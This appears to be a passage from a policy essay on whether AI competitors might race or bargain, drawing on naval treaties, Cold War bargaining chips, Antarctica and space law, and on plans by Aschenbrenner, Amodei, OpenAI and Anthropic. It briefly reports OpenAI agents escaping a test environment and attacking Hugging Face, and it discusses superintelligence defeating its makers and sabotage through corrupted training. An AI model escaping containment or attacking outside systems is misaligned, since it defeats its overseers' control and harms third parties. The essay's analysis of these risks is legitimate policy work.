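Britain wanted to build cruisers freely because they protected its trade routes, and France refused the proposed limits on submarines. The treaty therefore limited the size of individual cruisers to 10,000 tons and their guns to 8 inches, but not their number. Navies spent much of the 1920s building cruisers up to these limits. The United States and Britain tried and failed to agree on cruiser numbers at Geneva in 1927. The London treaty of 1930 set totals for cruisers, destroyers and submarines, and gave Japan a better ratio in some of these classes than in battleships.

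Many Japanese naval officers still regarded an inferior ratio as an insult and a danger. In December 1934 Japan announced that it would leave the Washington treaty, which expired at the end of 1936, and the large navies went back to building battleships. The ratio, which reflected naval strength in 1921, had limited battleship fleets for about 14 years, but it lasted only as long as Japan preferred a smaller share to a new race.

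Competition also continued through ships that no longer counted as battleships. The treaty let navies convert some unfinished hulls into aircraft carriers and so keep part of the value of ships they had officially given up. The American Lexington and Saratoga and the Japanese Akagi and Kaga, all on Hughes's list for scrapping, became carriers this way.

Hughes's plan set no limit on naval aircraft because commercial aircraft were considered too easy to adapt for military use. Compute resembles aircraft more than battleships, since the same chips can run a commercial model or a military one. A ratio for compute would have to include commercial data centres, or governments could build up capacity in them.

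### Weapons as bargaining chips

During the Cold War, American officials openly defended some weapons as bargaining chips. The United States and the Soviet Union began the Strategic Arms Limitation Talks (SALT) in 1969. In 1972 they signed a treaty that restricted defences against ballistic missiles and an interim agreement that froze the number of missile launchers.

The best-known bargaining chip was Safeguard, a system of interceptors to protect American missile and bomber bases. It survived in the Senate in 1969 by a single vote, cast by the Vice President (Woolf, 2020, *Bargaining With Nuclear Modernization*). A year later the Nixon administration argued publicly that it needed Safeguard as something to give up in the talks, and the programme survived again. Kissinger's office privately conceded in its *Special SALT Briefing Notes* (1972), written for the summit at which the two sides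 signed, that Congress would never have paid for the full system and that support for a four-site version came mainly from its use as a "bargaining chip".

The United States did largely trade Safeguard away. The treaty allowed each side two sites, a later protocol reduced this to one, and the only American site had closed by 1976. It is harder to tell whether having Safeguard to trade won any concessions from the Soviet Union. Cooper (2025), in *The Lost Art of the Bargaining Chip*, points out that the Soviet Union refused in 1967 to limit missile defences, but less than five years later signed a treaty limiting them, after the United States had pressed ahead with its own defences and with missiles carrying several warheads each. He calls the evidence circumstantial but compelling.

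Woolf replies that Soviet leaders probably knew how little support Safeguard had, and may have wanted limits anyway because of the cost and technical problems of their own defences. She also sees a tension in the case for such programmes, since Safeguard could hardly show a firm American commitment to missile defence and be expendable at the same time. The Senate votes seem to support her reading, because Soviet leaders had little reason to make concessions to remove a system that Congress might have cancelled anyway. But the votes can't settle the question, because nobody can know how the talks would have gone without Safeguard.

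Kissinger's office noted with satisfaction that the agreements affected no American offensive programme then under way. The U.S. Department of Defense confirms in its official history that they limited neither the number of warheads nor the modernisation of existing weapons. According to American Foreign Relations' *Arms Control and Disarmament*, the agreements even helped to advance new weapons, because the Defense Department and the Joint Chiefs of Staff would not approve them without several programmes, including the Trident submarine and a submarine-launched cruise missile.

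That cruise missile was itself partly a bargaining chip. *Cruise Missiles* (Arms Control Wonk, 2010), by the arms-control analyst Michael Krepon, traces modern cruise missiles to the Nixon administration's search for leverage over Moscow. Officials considered bargaining the missile away, according to the U.S. State Department's *Memorandum of Conversation*.

In it, Henry Kissinger and his aides discuss offering limits on 200 sea-launched cruise missiles and 75 bombers in return for limits on the Soviet Backfire bomber. When an aide asks what the United States would get, Kissinger answers "eyewash for Congress". By then the armed services and the NATO allies were finding uses for cruise missiles, which made the missiles harder to give up. Krepon observes that the missiles began as a negotiating manoeuvre but turned out to have significant military applications.

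Later talks produced a clearer trade. NATO decided in 1979 to place new American missiles in Europe unless the Soviet Union agreed to limit its own, and a 1987 treaty eliminated both sides' missiles of this kind. Woolf emphasises that the Soviet Union first reacted to the deployment by walking out of the talks, and that the reforming leader Mikhail Gorbachev had strong reasons of his own to settle. Cooper answers that the Soviet Union agreed to return in January 1985, before Gorbachev took power. They also disagree about the MX, a large American missile that President Reagan's administration defended as a bargaining chip. Woolf finds no evidence that the administration planned to cancel it. Cooper notes that the United States cut back production after the next treaty and cancelled a version that would have moved by rail.

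The record suggests that governments trade away bargaining chips that have few other uses or little support at home, and keep those that prove useful. Data centres are useful from the start, so a government that built them to bargain with would probably be reluctant to give them up.

Cooper's history also shows how much the date of a freeze matters, since each side favored one when it was ahead. In 1967 the United States was ahead in nuclear weapons and proposed that both sides stop where they were. The Soviet Union, which was catching up, refused. By the early 1980s the Soviet Union was ahead and supported a freeze that the Reagan administration opposed.

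### Antarctica and activity that does not count

Seven countries had claimed parts of Antarctica before the 1959 treaty: Argentina, Australia, Chile, France, New Zealand, Norway and the United Kingdom. As Arctic Portal's *International Agreements* notes, some claims overlap, and the United States and Russia each maintain a "basis of claim" without claiming any particular area.

A state can strengthen its title to remote land by occupying and administering it. In the 1940s and 1950s Argentina, Britain and Chile therefore built huts and opened post offices on the Antarctic Peninsula, which all three claimed. In 1952 an Argentine party fired over the heads of British men who were landing at Hope Bay. A station was valuable partly because it might strengthen a state's claim later, and each new one gave the other claimants a reason to build.

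Article IV of the Antarctic Treaty removed that reason. Under the text published by the United Nations (1961), signing the treaty neither gives up an old claim nor recognises anyone else's. "No acts or activities taking place while the present Treaty is in force" can support or weaken a claim, and no state may make a new claim or enlarge an old one. A government therefore gains no title by opening a station. Just as importantly, it loses none by closing one, so a claimant no longer has to keep up with its neighbours.

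In the terms of the arming model, Article IV sets the weight on later strength to zero but does not set anyone's share, so it is only half of a threat-independent settlement. Its protection also depends on what governments would do if the treaty collapsed. Under a literal reading, activity during the treaty would still not count, but a country that had run the only airfields and harbours in a region for decades would be hard to remove.

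This may be one reason states still work to keep a presence. Argentina and Chile have housed families at their bases, and an Argentine woman gave birth at one of them in 1978. Claimants issue stamps for their territories and name mountains in them. China, which has no claim, opened its fifth station in 2024.

The 1959 treaty also gives countries a reason to stay active in Antarctica. A country that joined after 1959 can vote on decisions only while it does substantial research there, such as running a station or sending an expedition. Science and prestige explain much of the activity too. No claimant has fought another for land there since the treaty came into force.

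### Why governments could agree on Antarctica

In 1959, nobody knew of anything in Antarctica worth the cost of extracting. The continent had no native population and little military use, and scientists from the twelve countries had just spent eighteen months working together there during the International Geophysical Year. The claimants had little to lose by waiting. Each superpower also cared more about keeping the other's weapons out than about pressing a claim of its own.

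The parties to the Antarctic Treaty did not have to decide whose territorial claims were right. British and Argentine officials could each go on believing that the peninsula belonged to their own country. At Washington, by contrast, governments had to agree on numerical limits and then destroy warships they had already paid for.

The treaty also allowed any government with a vote to call a conference to review it after 30 years. By then, interest in minerals had grown, and the parties had negotiated rules for mining that never came into force. In 1991 they replaced these rules with an agreement that bans mining, and from 2048 any voting government can ask for a conference to review it. The ban has held so far, but nobody has yet shown that mining in Antarctica would be profitable, so we don't know whether it would hold if governments expected a large and certain profit.

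Compute lacks most of these advantages. It is already valuable, its owners use it every day, and few would accept a rule that postponed deciding who controls it. Resources that nobody can yet reach, such as most of those in space, are more like Antarctica in 1959.

### Orbits, frequencies and data centres in space

The Outer Space Treaty of 1967 goes further than the Antarctic Treaty. Article II says that space, including the Moon and other celestial bodies, is "not subject to national appropriation", whether by a claim of sovereignty, by use or by occupation, so a state that lands first on an asteroid gets no title to it. The treaty preserves no earlier claims, because no government had made any that others took seriously.

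The treaty does not clearly say who owns extracted material. A 2015 US law lets American citizens own what they extract, and Luxembourg, the United Arab Emirates and Japan have passed similar laws. A company with the first working mine on the Moon might therefore own everything it dug up without owning the ground. If that reading of the treaty prevails, early capacity will matter a great deal even though nobody can claim territory.

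Satellites need radio frequencies, and priority in using them depends partly on who files first. Governments file plans with the International Telecommunication Union (ITU), a United Nations agency, on behalf of their satellite operators. For most services, a later applicant must coordinate with earlier ones to avoid interfering with them. This gives the earlier applicant a stronger negotiating position, though not ownership of its orbit.

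Filing is much cheaper than launching, so the system attracts claims for satellites that may never exist. Tonga filed for 16 positions above the equator in the late 1980s, far more than it could use, and later leased out some of those it secured. The ITU tries to limit this with deadlines. An operator normally has seven years to start using its frequencies. Under rules adopted in 2019, a large constellation must then have 10% of its satellites in orbit within two years of that deadline, half within five years and all within seven. A plan counts at first but stops counting if the operator does not build, a test Hughes did not apply to the British ships.

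Recent filings are far larger. In December 2025 Chinese applicants filed through the ITU for about 200,000 satellites. In January 2026 SpaceX asked the US Federal Communications Commission, which licenses American satellites, for permission to operate up to a million satellites as data centres in orbit. The company argued that near-constant sunlight would make them an efficient way to meet demand for AI computing. A plan of that size may also be partly a way to reserve room before competitors do, which operators have good commercial reasons to want.

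No applicant appears to have linked its filing to a settlement after AGI. SpaceX cites energy and demand, and the Chinese filings concern frequencies and orbits. Orbital data centres, if they work, would give their owners more compute and so a stronger position in any later division. That connection is inferred from what the satellites could do, and the filings contain no evidence that anyone is seeking orbits for that purpose.

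## American plans to gain a lead first and offer terms afterwards

Unlike the satellite filings, two American essays from 2024 describe something close to a settlement after AGI. Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher, and Dario Amodei, chief executive of the AI company Anthropic, both wanted democracies to build a lead in AI and then use it to offer terms to China and other rivals. Neither wrote on behalf of a government, but their essays are evidence of how prominent people in the industry reasoned at the time.

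### Aschenbrenner's two-year lead

Aschenbrenner's "The Free World Must Prevail" starts from the military value of superintelligence. His example of a decisive technological lead is the Gulf War of 1991, in which a coalition with weapons 20 to 30 years ahead of Iraq's won the ground war in 100 hours and lost 292 soldiers. He argues that if superintelligence compressed a century of military progress into less than a decade, a lead of one to three years could be just as decisive. He expects such a lead to defeat even nuclear deterrence, because better sensors and swarms of tiny drones could find and disable submarines and missile launchers.

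He wants the United States and its allies to be about two years ahead. He argues that with a lead of only two months, fear of China would make them rush through the most dangerous stage of development. With two years, they could pause for six months to make their systems safe and still finish first. To gain this lead, the United States would protect its laboratories' secrets from theft and build the largest computing clusters at home. He takes China seriously as a competitor because in ten years it had added about as much generating capacity as the United States had in total.

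Once it was clear that the United States would "decisively win", it would offer China and other adversaries a deal. It would promise not to interfere in their affairs and would share the peaceful benefits of superintelligence. They would accept safety rules and limits on the spread of the technology.

Aschenbrenner doesn't say what would happen if China refused. He assumes its leaders would see that they had no other option, because they would face a country that could defeat them with few losses of its own. He would still offer them concessions because a desperate rival might try to sabotage the Western projects. The concessions are meant to avert a threat that China could still carry out at the time of the offer but soon could not.

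He considers an earlier treaty fanciful. He argues that nuclear arms control in the 1980s was stable because each superpower kept thousands of warheads, so neither could gain much by cheating. But if a few months' lead in superintelligence would be decisive, a country could cheat its way to that lead with a secret crash programme. He also cites the Washington naval treaty as a case where arms limits made a fast-changing situation less stable.

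Aschenbrenner went on to found an investment fund focused on AI. He does not appear to have revised the plan in print.

### Amodei's entente

Amodei proposed an "entente strategy" in his October 2024 essay *Machines of Loving Grace*. A coalition of democracies would seek a clear advantage in "powerful AI", his term for roughly AGI: systems smarter than Nobel Prize winners in most fields, running in millions of copies. The coalition would secure its own supply of chips, scale up quickly and keep chips and chip-making equipment from its adversaries. Amodei does not say how long the advantage should last, but thinks even a temporary one would help.

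While building military superiority, the coalition would share the benefits of AI with any country that supported its strategy of promoting democracy. As more countries joined, its worst adversaries would become isolated, until they too were better off accepting its offer. They would have to give up competing with the democracies, but in return they would receive the benefits of AI and avoid fighting a superior enemy.

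An autocrat would have reason to distrust these terms. Amodei hopes that democracies would use their better AI to get information past censors and give dissidents tools that dictators could not block. *Amodei's AI Plan To Democratize China*, a commentary published in January 2025, describes a sequence in which the benefits of AI persuade autocracies to stop competing and the same technology then defeats their censorship. A Chinese leader who accepted this bargain might expect it to bring down the Communist Party. Aschenbrenner, by contrast, offers not to interfere.

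### How Amodei's position has moved

In January 2025, after the Chinese company DeepSeek released a model that rivalled some American ones, Amodei wrote an essay defending export controls. ArnoldIT's *A Case for Export Controls in the Wake of Deepseek Kerfuffle* (2025) reproduces his description of a "bipolar world", in which China obtains millions of chips. He doubted that the balance would last, because China could direct more talent and money to military uses of AI. 404 Media's *Anthropic CEO Says Limiting China's Access to AI Chips Is Existentially Important* quotes the alternative, a "unipolar world" in which the United States and its allies might turn a temporary lead into a lasting one, since AI can help build better AI. Neither passage mentions an offer to China.

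A year later, Amodei took a firmer position in his essay *The Adolescence of Technology*. He opposes selling the Chinese Communist Party any chips, chip-making tools or data centres. He reasons that China is several years behind in making advanced chips in quantity, and that powerful AI will probably arrive within those years. A dominant coalition of democracies could then "contain" autocracies and limit their use of AI for repression. He lists five defences against the misuse of AI to seize power, none of which involves offering China something in return for giving up the race.

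He also objects to a stable balance of power, in which several powers have strong AI and none can defeat the others. Each autocracy could still repress its own people, who would have no powerful AI to resist with. As a stronger version of his view, he raises the possibility that autocracy will be unacceptable once powerful AI exists. This would make it hard to promise an autocracy that it will be left alone.

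Amodei has also become more explicit about the dangers of AI within democracies. He wants to bar democracies from using AI for mass surveillance or propaganda against their own citizens, and he favours an international taboo on the worst abuses. By September 2026 he was calling for industry coordination and global cooperation on the pace of AI progress.

### Dominance with concessions

In both 2024 plans, the leading side dominates and offers concessions, but neither plan would divide compute, territory or any other resource between the parties. Aschenbrenner would make the offer only once the contest is effectively over. Amodei hopes for an "eternal 1991", a lasting version of the moment when the Soviet Union collapsed and democracies had the upper hand. Tegmark, in *The AGI Entente Delusion*, calls the strategy fundamentally flawed and says others privately refer to it as "hegemony" or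 "crush China".

These plans still involve some bargaining. Aschenbrenner would make concessions because China could do damage before losing, and China could presumably ask for more if it could do more damage. But the lead is mainly meant to leave China with so little bargaining power that it accepts terms written by others.

Noahpinion's later *23 low-regret recommendations for AI policy* comes closer to the bargaining motive. It recommends extending the American lead over China to gain time to manage risks and to increase American leverage. It also recommends developing technology to verify agreements between parties that distrust each other. Here the lead is meant to improve the terms of an agreement that the other side could still refuse. These are the views of policy writers, however, and the lead would also be useful to a government that wanted no agreement.

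### Would rivals let the lead grow?

Aschenbrenner's and Amodei's plans both depend on China not starting a war as the American lead grows. The political scientist Graham Allison counted 16 historical cases in which a rising power challenged a leading one, and 12 ended in war. The Soviet Union did accept its end peacefully in 1991, but Moscow kept its nuclear weapons and did not have to fear conquest. An American lead that could disable those weapons would have put Soviet leaders in a much worse position.

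Hendrycks, Schmidt and Wang argue in *Superintelligence Strategy* (2025) that rivals would intervene before any state won the race. If a state rushes to build superintelligence and loses control of it, every state is in danger. If it keeps control, it may gain what they call a strategic monopoly and leave other states at its mercy. Its rivals therefore have a reason to stop the project. They could secretly corrupt the AI's training, attack the data centres' computers or, as a last resort, bomb the data centres. Every state knows this, so the threat should deter them all from seeking a monopoly.

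The paper calls this situation Mutual Assured AI Malfunction, after the nuclear doctrine of mutual assured destruction, and holds that it already exists between the AI superpowers. To keep it stable, the paper recommends that states make clear in advance how they would escalate, open their data centres to some inspection and build them far from cities. It cites a precedent for such thinking from the early 1960s, when the United States seriously considered crippling China's nuclear programme.

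If this deterrence works, it weakens the dominance motive but may strengthen the bargaining motive. No state can conquer the rest, so states have to coexist or settle, but they can still compete for capacity in the meantime. Hendrycks and his co-authors expect a country's power to depend on how capable its AIs are and how many chips it has to run them, and they urge the United States to manufacture advanced chips at home. The ability to sabotage a rival would also count as strength, because it would leave the rival worse off without a settlement.

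It is hard to tell permitted competition from a forbidden bid for monopoly, because a large data centre could serve either purpose. *Coercive Cooperation* argues that, when the effects of AI are so uncertain, building up strength to deter a rival looks the same as seeking superiority. A nervous government might therefore sabotage a commercial project, or hesitate too long over a military one.

A rival must also decide how large a lead it can tolerate. *Crucial Considerations in ASI Deterrence*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, notes that China is unlikely to be at America's mercy if its AI stays nearly as good. But if AI takes over AI research, a small lead could grow very quickly, and by the time the danger is obvious it may be too late for sabotage. Aschenbrenner expects the temptation to disable the leader's computers to make this period dangerous, but he regards a large American lead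 as the safest way through it.

*AGI governance through multi sovereign deterrence* proposes letting many states threaten sabotage and putting compute under a joint body. This would make it harder for one power to decide alone what counts as a bid for monopoly, but it would also give more states the means to attack.

### The Manhattan Trap

In *The Manhattan Trap*, Katzke and Futerman (2024) accept the two assumptions behind the race and argue that they count against it. The assumptions are that superintelligence would give its first owner a decisive military advantage, and that governments understand this and act rationally to survive. The title refers to proposals for an American AGI project modeled on the one that built the atomic bomb. A congressional commission had recommended such a project the month before the paper appeared.

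The first danger they derive is war. If superintelligence could neutralize a nuclear deterrent, a nuclear-armed rival would have reason to attack the project before it was finished, perhaps with cyber or conventional weapons in the hope of keeping the war limited. The leader could avoid this if its rivals did not understand the stakes, but then it would have no reason to race. It could try to hide the project, but the project would probably be too large to hide. Or its rivals could hold off because they expected to win themselves, but then the race would be close and leave no time to spare for safety.

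A project that avoided war would still have to keep control of its AI. The first developer gains a decisive advantage only if AI improves very fast, since slower progress would give others time to catch up or intervene. But fast progress leaves little time to work out how to control the AI, and a system that could defeat every army could also defeat its makers. Even a controlled superintelligence would give the few people in charge of it the same advantage over their fellow citizens, so a race meant to defend democracy from China could end it in the United States.

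Katzke and Futerman conclude that the rivals face a trust dilemma: each prefers to hold back as long as the other does. Their illustrative payoffs for one state are:

| | Rival holds back | Rival races |
|---|---|---|
| This state holds back | 10 | 0 |
| This state races | 2 | 1 |

If p is the probability that the rival holds back, holding back is worth 10p and racing is worth 2p + (1 − p). Holding back is therefore better whenever p is above one ninth, or about 11%. For this reason, Katzke and Futerman think inspections could be enough even if they were far from perfect. They also expect cheating to be visible, because a superintelligence project would need very large data centres, though they concede that training spread over many sites would be harder to detect.

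The result depends heavily on valuing sole victory at 2. A government that expected to control its AI and avoid war might value it at 12, and would then race regardless of what its rival did. *Coercive Cooperation* uses less reassuring numbers: cooperation is worth 95 to each side, sole victory 100 and defeat −100. A side certain of success would gain slightly by seeking dominance. If failure meant defeat, though, the attempt would need more than a 97.5% chance of success to be worth more than cooperation. The case for restraint is therefore strong unless leaders are confident of success.

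Whether a country races also depends on how far it trusts its rival not to. In another example from Katzke and Futerman, the United States sees a 10% chance of losing control of its own superintelligence, but a 20% chance that China will build one if America does not. If it considers both outcomes equally bad, it builds one. LawAI, an institute that studies law and AI, agrees with Katzke and Futerman that racing would be against both countries' interests, but a government already convinced that its rival is racing needs a way to find out that it is wrong.

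Even if countries accepted the argument of The Manhattan Trap, they would still have a reason to build capacity for bargaining. Katzke and Futerman would restrict projects to build superintelligence, and they think arms control for AI in general is unlikely to succeed. Countries could obey a treaty against superintelligence projects and keep building ordinary data centres, which would still strengthen their position in a later settlement. The paper's argument also concerns a sudden leap in capability. If AI improves gradually and several countries keep pace, a race for outright victory makes less sense, but the countries are more likely to end up negotiating, and capacity they built earlier could get them better terms.

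### Contain and Verify

In "Contain and Verify" (2025), Steven Adler, who previously worked on AGI readiness at OpenAI, argues that the competition has no finish line, because being first does not stop China from building the same thing later. If China's AI could disrupt American nuclear command systems even a small fraction of the time, the United States would not be safe just because its own AI could do the same to China more reliably. The United States would have to keep China from ever reaching that level, which Adler calls containment. China has the same interest in limiting American AI.

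The United States would also need to confirm that China had stopped. Otherwise China might overtake it, or lose control of an AI in the rush to catch up. Adler says methods for proving that a country is not building AGI have received very little study. He thinks the United States might need a dominant lead to make China yield, but that such a lead is far from assured. The methods would be useful even without that lead, since they could also support an agreement to avoid the race. He also wants both countries to make themselves less vulnerable to powerful AI, so that coming second would be less harmful.

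One critic replied that lasting containment would require everyone on Earth to commit never to build superintelligence, and that no defence against a superintelligence would work. Another could think of no reason for China to yield. Adler suggested that the two countries might instead agree to build powerful AI only together. He added that espionage could inadvertently help, because inspections would reveal fewer secrets if each side already knew much of what the other was doing.

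### A promise the leader no longer needs to keep

Aschenbrenner's offer comes when the United States is about to win, and Amodei's reaches the strongest adversaries when they can no longer compete. In either case, China would be accepting a promise from a country that could soon break it with few consequences. *AI takeoff and nuclear war* applies Fearon's explanation of war to this situation. If one country is about to build a superweapon, both it and its rival would prefer a deal in which the weapon is never used. But the rival may still want to attack immediately, because nothing guarantees that the owner will keep its word.

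Suppose that the United States leads, but China can still attack its data centres. A fight now would destroy half of the prize, and the United States would have a 90% chance of winning what was left. A year later, it could win with certainty and without damage. With the formula for Nash's solution from earlier, the shares would be:

| | US gets from fighting | China gets from fighting | US share in a deal | China's share in a deal |
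|---|---|---|---|---|
| Now | 45% | 5% | 70% | 30% |
| A year later | 100% | 0% | 100% | 0% |

The United States would gladly promise China 30% today, but in a year it would have no reason to keep that promise. If China is sure the promise will be broken, it does better to attack now for an expected 5%, and the United States gets 45% instead of 70%. The leader therefore also loses when it cannot bind itself to keep its promise.

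Even a fairly unreliable promise could prevent an attack. China would prefer the deal if it saw more than a one-in-six chance of the United States keeping its word, since a sixth of the promised 30% is the 5% it could expect from attacking. But China has a better alternative earlier in the race. If it could expect 20% of the prize by continuing to compete, it would prefer the deal only if it thought the promise at least two-thirds likely to hold. A plan to win first and be generous afterwards may therefore discourage a last-minute attack without discouraging the years of racing before it.

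Aschenbrenner's case for trusting American power rests partly on the country's constitutional tradition. Katzke and Futerman's point about concentrated power undermines this argument, because whoever controlled a superintelligence might be able to ignore courts and elections. The parts of the offer that would cost a very rich country almost nothing, such as sharing medicines, are easier to believe. Leaving a hostile government alone is a larger concession, especially if many people in the leading country come to share the view that autocracy is no longer acceptable.

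Adler's argument gives the leader a better reason to keep its word. If the United States needs inspectors inside China for decades, it must keep offering China something in return. This reason lasts only while inspection is preferable to force, because a leader strong enough to destroy every suspicious data centre would not need China's consent.

The leader could also make a concession in advance that it cannot easily reverse. It might let China keep enough chips to remain a serious competitor, or avoid developing weapons that threaten China's nuclear deterrent. China could then retaliate if the leader broke its promises. But the two plans largely rule out such concessions. Amodei's plan depends on denying China chips, and Aschenbrenner expects the American lead to overcome nuclear deterrence. China would have to obtain its own capacity to enforce the bargain, which gives it a reason to build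 compute even if it never expects to win.

Katzke and Futerman cite a war game about a race to transformative AI in which the countries that fell behind regularly ended up in direct military conflict. The game's designers said those countries would feel justified in attacking partly because no earlier treaty covered other states' autonomy. Players risk nothing, so they may attack more readily than governments would. Still, a country that signs a guarantee before anyone leads does not yet know whether it will need the protection itself.

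## Why AI companies say they need to stay at the frontier

Under these American plans, the lead would belong largely to a few companies, which have their own reasons for wanting it. OpenAI and Anthropic argue that only companies at the frontier, meaning those with the most capable models, can influence how others develop AI. They also need revenue, and customers pay for the best models. Some of their leaders believe that whoever controls AGI will shape the world that follows. This belief comes closest to the bargaining motive, but a company can hold it without expecting a settlement with a rival.

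### Influence, revenue and power

OpenAI argued in its 2018 Charter, a short statement of principles, that it had to be "on the cutting edge of AI capabilities" to have influence, because advocacy on policy and safety would not be enough. Anthropic makes a version of this argument in its *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary rules for managing catastrophic risks. It reasons that if one developer paused while others carried on, the least careful companies would set the pace of AI development, and the more careful ones would no longer be able to do safety research.

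Amodei calls his strategy for Anthropic a "race to the top", in which companies compete on safety as well as on products. He wrote in an essay of 30 November 2026 that when people join Anthropic because of a responsible practice, he asks them to say so to the companies they turned down, which then usually take more interest in the practice. The blogger thezvi, in *On Dario’s Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, replies that a company can do this from second or joint first place, as Amodei admits. The argument therefore supports staying close to the frontier, but not pulling ahead.

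Some outsiders have influence without building frontier models. METR, a non-profit that evaluates AI systems, reviewed Anthropic's internal data and interviewed its staff in 2026, though at Anthropic's invitation.

AI companies also have a simpler, commercial reason to stay at the frontier. *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (Karpf, 2026) notes that Anthropic had reported two profitable quarters in a row and was preparing to sell shares to the public, with talk of a potential market worth $30 trillion. One per cent of that would be $300 billion. A company that expects such a market has reason to buy a lot of compute even if it never thinks about a settlement.

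Statements about power are less common and harder to interpret. In its 2018 Charter, OpenAI promised to use any influence it obtained over AGI's deployment for everyone's benefit, which assumes that a successful developer would have such influence. Sam Altman, its chief executive, wrote in April 2026 that AGI has a "ring of power" quality that makes people do crazy things. According to Euronews (2026), he thought the only answer was to share the technology widely so that nobody holds the ring. In *We Must Pace the Frontier*, Amodei (2026) gives a reason closer to the dominance motive, which is that declining to build AI could leave it to authoritarian powers.

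The most suggestive evidence comes from inside Anthropic, but it is second-hand. The Week's *Anthropic* summarises a Washington Post article in which a former employee says many colleagues think that acquiring more power is the responsible thing for the company to do. According to the article, Amodei often describes to staff a future in which AI companies have the power of nation-states. A company that powerful would have plenty to bargain with, but neither remark mentions a deal with rivals, and someone who expected AI companies to become that powerful might equally want to win outright.

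### OpenAI's promise to step aside

OpenAI once promised a settlement of its own in its Charter. It worried that the last stage of AGI development could become a race with no time for safety precautions, so it promised that if a "value-aligned, safety-conscious project" came close to building AGI first, it would stop competing with that project and start assisting it. The details would depend on the case, but a typical trigger would be a better-than-even chance that the project would succeed in the next two years.

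OpenAI's promise resembles a value handshake in that two rivals would stop competing and work on a single system. But OpenAI said it would consider its mission fulfilled if its work helped others build AGI that benefits everyone, and it did not ask for a share of control in proportion to its strength. A company that valued a rival's safe AGI as much as its own would gain nothing by building capacity to get better terms in a settlement.

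However, the clause rewards whoever is ahead. If two companies trusted each other's values and both adopted it, the first to reach the trigger would gain the other's help and would probably make the main decisions from then on. If the companies cared at all about who made those decisions, they would race to reach the trigger. The clause would spare them the dangerous last two years of the race, but it would also give them less time to get ahead.

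OpenAI left the most important terms open. It did not explain who would judge a rival's values or estimate its chances of success, although the rival would have reason to exaggerate both and OpenAI's investors would have reason to doubt them. Nor did it define assistance, which could mean anything from lending a few safety researchers to handing over every chip. OpenAI also did not specify in the Charter whether a government project or a Chinese company could qualify, or what it would do if two projects qualified at once.

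Two projects could easily qualify at once. *Amodei Declares That Pretraining Is Paused For Six Weeks* (StanislavKrym, 2026) reproduces a passage in which Amodei writes that American frontier companies are rarely more than a few months apart. With gaps that small, several companies would approach AGI almost together, and each could argue that the others should assist it.

OpenAI's structure originally gave the clause some support. OpenAI's 2023 post *Planning for AGI and beyond* presented the clause alongside a cap on investors' returns, which was meant to weaken the temptation to take catastrophic risks for profit. OpenAI restructured in 2025 and gave investors ordinary shares without that cap. *OpenAI changed its mission statement 6 times in 9 years* (Gioino, 2026) reports that the company also removed the word "safely" from its mission statement.

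In April 2026 OpenAI published new principles that omit the promise to step aside. heise online's *OpenAI redefines its mission* describes a shift towards economic benefits and who receives them. The old Charter, which contains the promise, was still on OpenAI's website in June 2026, but rivals would be unwise to rely on that promise. In the arming model, a promise that nobody expects to be kept gives the other side no reason to spend less.

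### Anthropic's commitment to wait when it leads

Anthropic's earlier policy committed the company not to train or deploy models without adequate safeguards, whatever other developers did. Version 3.0, which took effect on 24 February 2026, made some of its commitments depend on what competitors do. Those commitments concern "highly capable" models, which Anthropic defined roughly as those able to compress two years of AI progress, at the 2018–2024 rate, into one year.

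| Situation | Anthropic's commitment |
|---|---|
| Anthropic has such a model, or soon will, and clearly no competitor is close | Delay as needed until it can make a strong argument that catastrophic risk is contained, or until it no longer has a significant lead |
| Every competitor with such a model, or close to one, can make a strong safety argument | Delay as needed until its own protections are at least as good |
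| A competitor is close and cannot make a strong safety argument | No commitment to delay |

The last row follows from the other two and describes the race that safety-minded developers fear most. Anthropic says that pausing in that situation could make the world less safe. GovAI's *Anthropic's RSP v3.0* reports another justification, which is that the old policy gave Anthropic a reason not to admit that a model had crossed a danger threshold, because admitting it could trigger very costly protections or even a pause.

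After readers asked about the wording, Anthropic (2026) clarified in April that it could still pause whenever it saw fit. The July 2026 version kept the commitments in the table and added that Anthropic would "strongly consider" pausing in other cases to make its models safer. But a competitor that wants to know what Anthropic will do can rely only on what it has promised, not on its freedom to pause.

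Anthropic promises to wait when it is ahead, unlike OpenAI, which had promised to give way when it was behind. A lead therefore lets Anthropic slow down, a use that involves neither conquest nor bargaining. If Anthropic were four months ahead and stopped regarding its lead as significant once it fell to one month, it would have committed itself to at most three months of delay. If more compute had put it eight months ahead, the limit would be seven months.

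This is the reasoning behind Aschenbrenner's two-year lead, applied to a company, and it has the same weakness. Competitors see only the additional compute and cannot know whether Anthropic will use its lead to work on safety or to win. If they build more in response, the lead that was supposed to allow a pause disappears. Anthropic also decides for itself what counts as a significant lead.

### Calls to slow down together

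If no company can risk pausing alone, companies might agree to slow down together. In July 2026, employees of Anthropic, OpenAI, Google and other developers signed a public letter called "Pacing the Frontier". Its central claim was that industry, government and society "may need the option to buy time" to deal with emerging risks (quoted in Reece 2026). The letter did not bind the signatories' employers.

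Amodei adopted the phrase on 12 September in *We Must Pace the Frontier*. He had concluded that progress since the summer had become too fast for safety work to keep up, partly because AI was helping to build its successors. He also cited a July incident in which hundreds of OpenAI's agents escaped a test environment and attacked Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. He proposed that companies give independent evaluators the kind of access employees have, that developers in democracies coordinate their pace, and that governments seek an understanding with China.

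*AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* (Berkowitz, 2026) reports that the four biggest AI developers responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. The Indian Express' *Should frontier AI development slow down?* quotes Altman's promise to admit evaluators too, and Elon Musk's reply that "Dario is right". But ETV Bharat reported on 15 September that Meta CEO Mark Zuckerberg had implied an industry-wide slowdown was unnecessary, pointing to Meta's own decision to delay a model over safety and security concerns.

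During Cold War nuclear talks, each superpower favoured a freeze when it was ahead, and critics suspect Amodei of doing the same. Karpf observes that Anthropic was winning the race it wanted to slow. The American Conservative's *Dario Amodei’s AI Cartel* argues that expensive safety rules would keep out new competitors. The responses only partly fit this suspicion. Musk supported a slower pace even though his company was not in the lead, and a leader that cared only about its position would have little reason to let outsiders inspect its work.

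An agreement between competitors to slow down might also be illegal. *AI Pacing Agreements*, a guide for companies by the law firm Holland & Knight, explains that American antitrust law could treat such a deal as an agreement to restrict output or innovation. Amodei therefore asked for a waiver, while Altman said companies could begin some of the work without one. A deal under OpenAI's Charter clause, in which one company stops competing with another, might face the same objection. Companies that wanted to agree on their shares before AGI would probably need the government's permission.

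### Anthropic's six-week delay

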